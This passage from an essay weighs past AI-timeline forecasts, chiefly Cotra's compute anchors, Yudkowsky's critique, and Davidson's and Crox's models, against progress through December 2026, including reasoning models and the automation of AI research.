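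OpenAI's o3-mini is a "reasoning model", which means that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this well with reinforcement learning, in which developers give a model many problems whose answers a computer can check, let it attempt each one many times, and adjust its parameters to make the successful chains of reasoning more likely. Someone who wants a better answer can then have the model use more computation while it runs. Every leading company adopted this approach within about a year, and it is a large part of why AI has moved so far beyond GPT-4.

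Alexander does not count reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning as the change of paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. The length of tasks AI can do grew visibly faster from 2024 because of this training, but the models are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and forecasters can still express the improvement as a multiple of computation. Reinforcement learning is also an old idea, which DeepMind used for AlphaGo in 2016. However, reasoning models changed where the computation goes. Cotra assumed a fixed amount of computation for each subjective second of work, while a reasoning model can use a thousand times as much on a hard question as on an easy one.

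Yudkowsky had set a lower bar himself: any shift within deep learning that made the computation required halve faster than every two years. He was right by that standard, because a threefold yearly gain halves it about every eight months. He had also mocked the assumption about algorithms as the sort of adjustable number that could make any model produce a date 30 years away. Cotra's account of how she chose the number gives no sign that she was aiming for a date, and she used the only suitable study she knew of, but it was the number that turned out to be most wrong.

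Yudkowsky was less successful in expecting that better methods would use computation so differently that Cotra's kind of measurement would stop working. So far, better methods have raised the return on computation, but computation is still worth measuring. He did allow for this, writing that if AGI came as early as 2025, it might come by a route that some researchers already knew, and Cotra's forecast would have failed for some other reason. Alexander reads him as arguing that AI would arrive before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because something replaced it, and credits him with being broadly right. Yudkowsky deserves only modest credit, because he declined to name a median year and said only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Such a loose forecast is much easier to get right than Cotra's, which gave a probability for every year.

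### The position in December 2026

AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November 2026 mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers open since 1859. AI systems have more trouble with ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the group's own research, and no model met the standard the group expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

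Davidson's model forecasts how long AI will take to go from being able to perform 20% of tasks to being able to perform all of them. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, his best guess is that this requires 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his median estimate is that it would take three years. Crox's central scenario had AI automating about 20% of AI research by the end of 2026. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. The measures differ because Crox counts tasks by their economic value and Anthropic's staff still supervise the work, but the scenario is roughly on schedule. Davidson's three years start when AI can perform 20% of all cognitive work, and AI research is easier to automate than most other jobs, so that period has probably not begun.

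Well-informed people still disagree about what comes next. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate that Patel published two weeks after the essay, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that self-improving AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Patel's dates are close to Crox's, while Erdil's median is eight years later than the date suggested by the trillionfold growth in the table above and 12 years earlier than Cotra's median.

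These forecasters mostly agree about how fast computation and algorithms have been improving, and the record since 2020 supports them. It has barely tested their estimates of how much computation and algorithmic progress AGI needs; the only evidence so far is that the two lifetime figures were too low. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, effective compute will be about 10^33 FLOP, near the genome anchor, but Cotra's anchors are spread so widely that almost any date between 2024 and 2037 would fall close to one of them. Someone who knew nothing about brains and spread their guesses evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP would have had a midpoint of about 3 × 10^32, which effective compute will reach in 2029 if it keeps growing at the recent rate.
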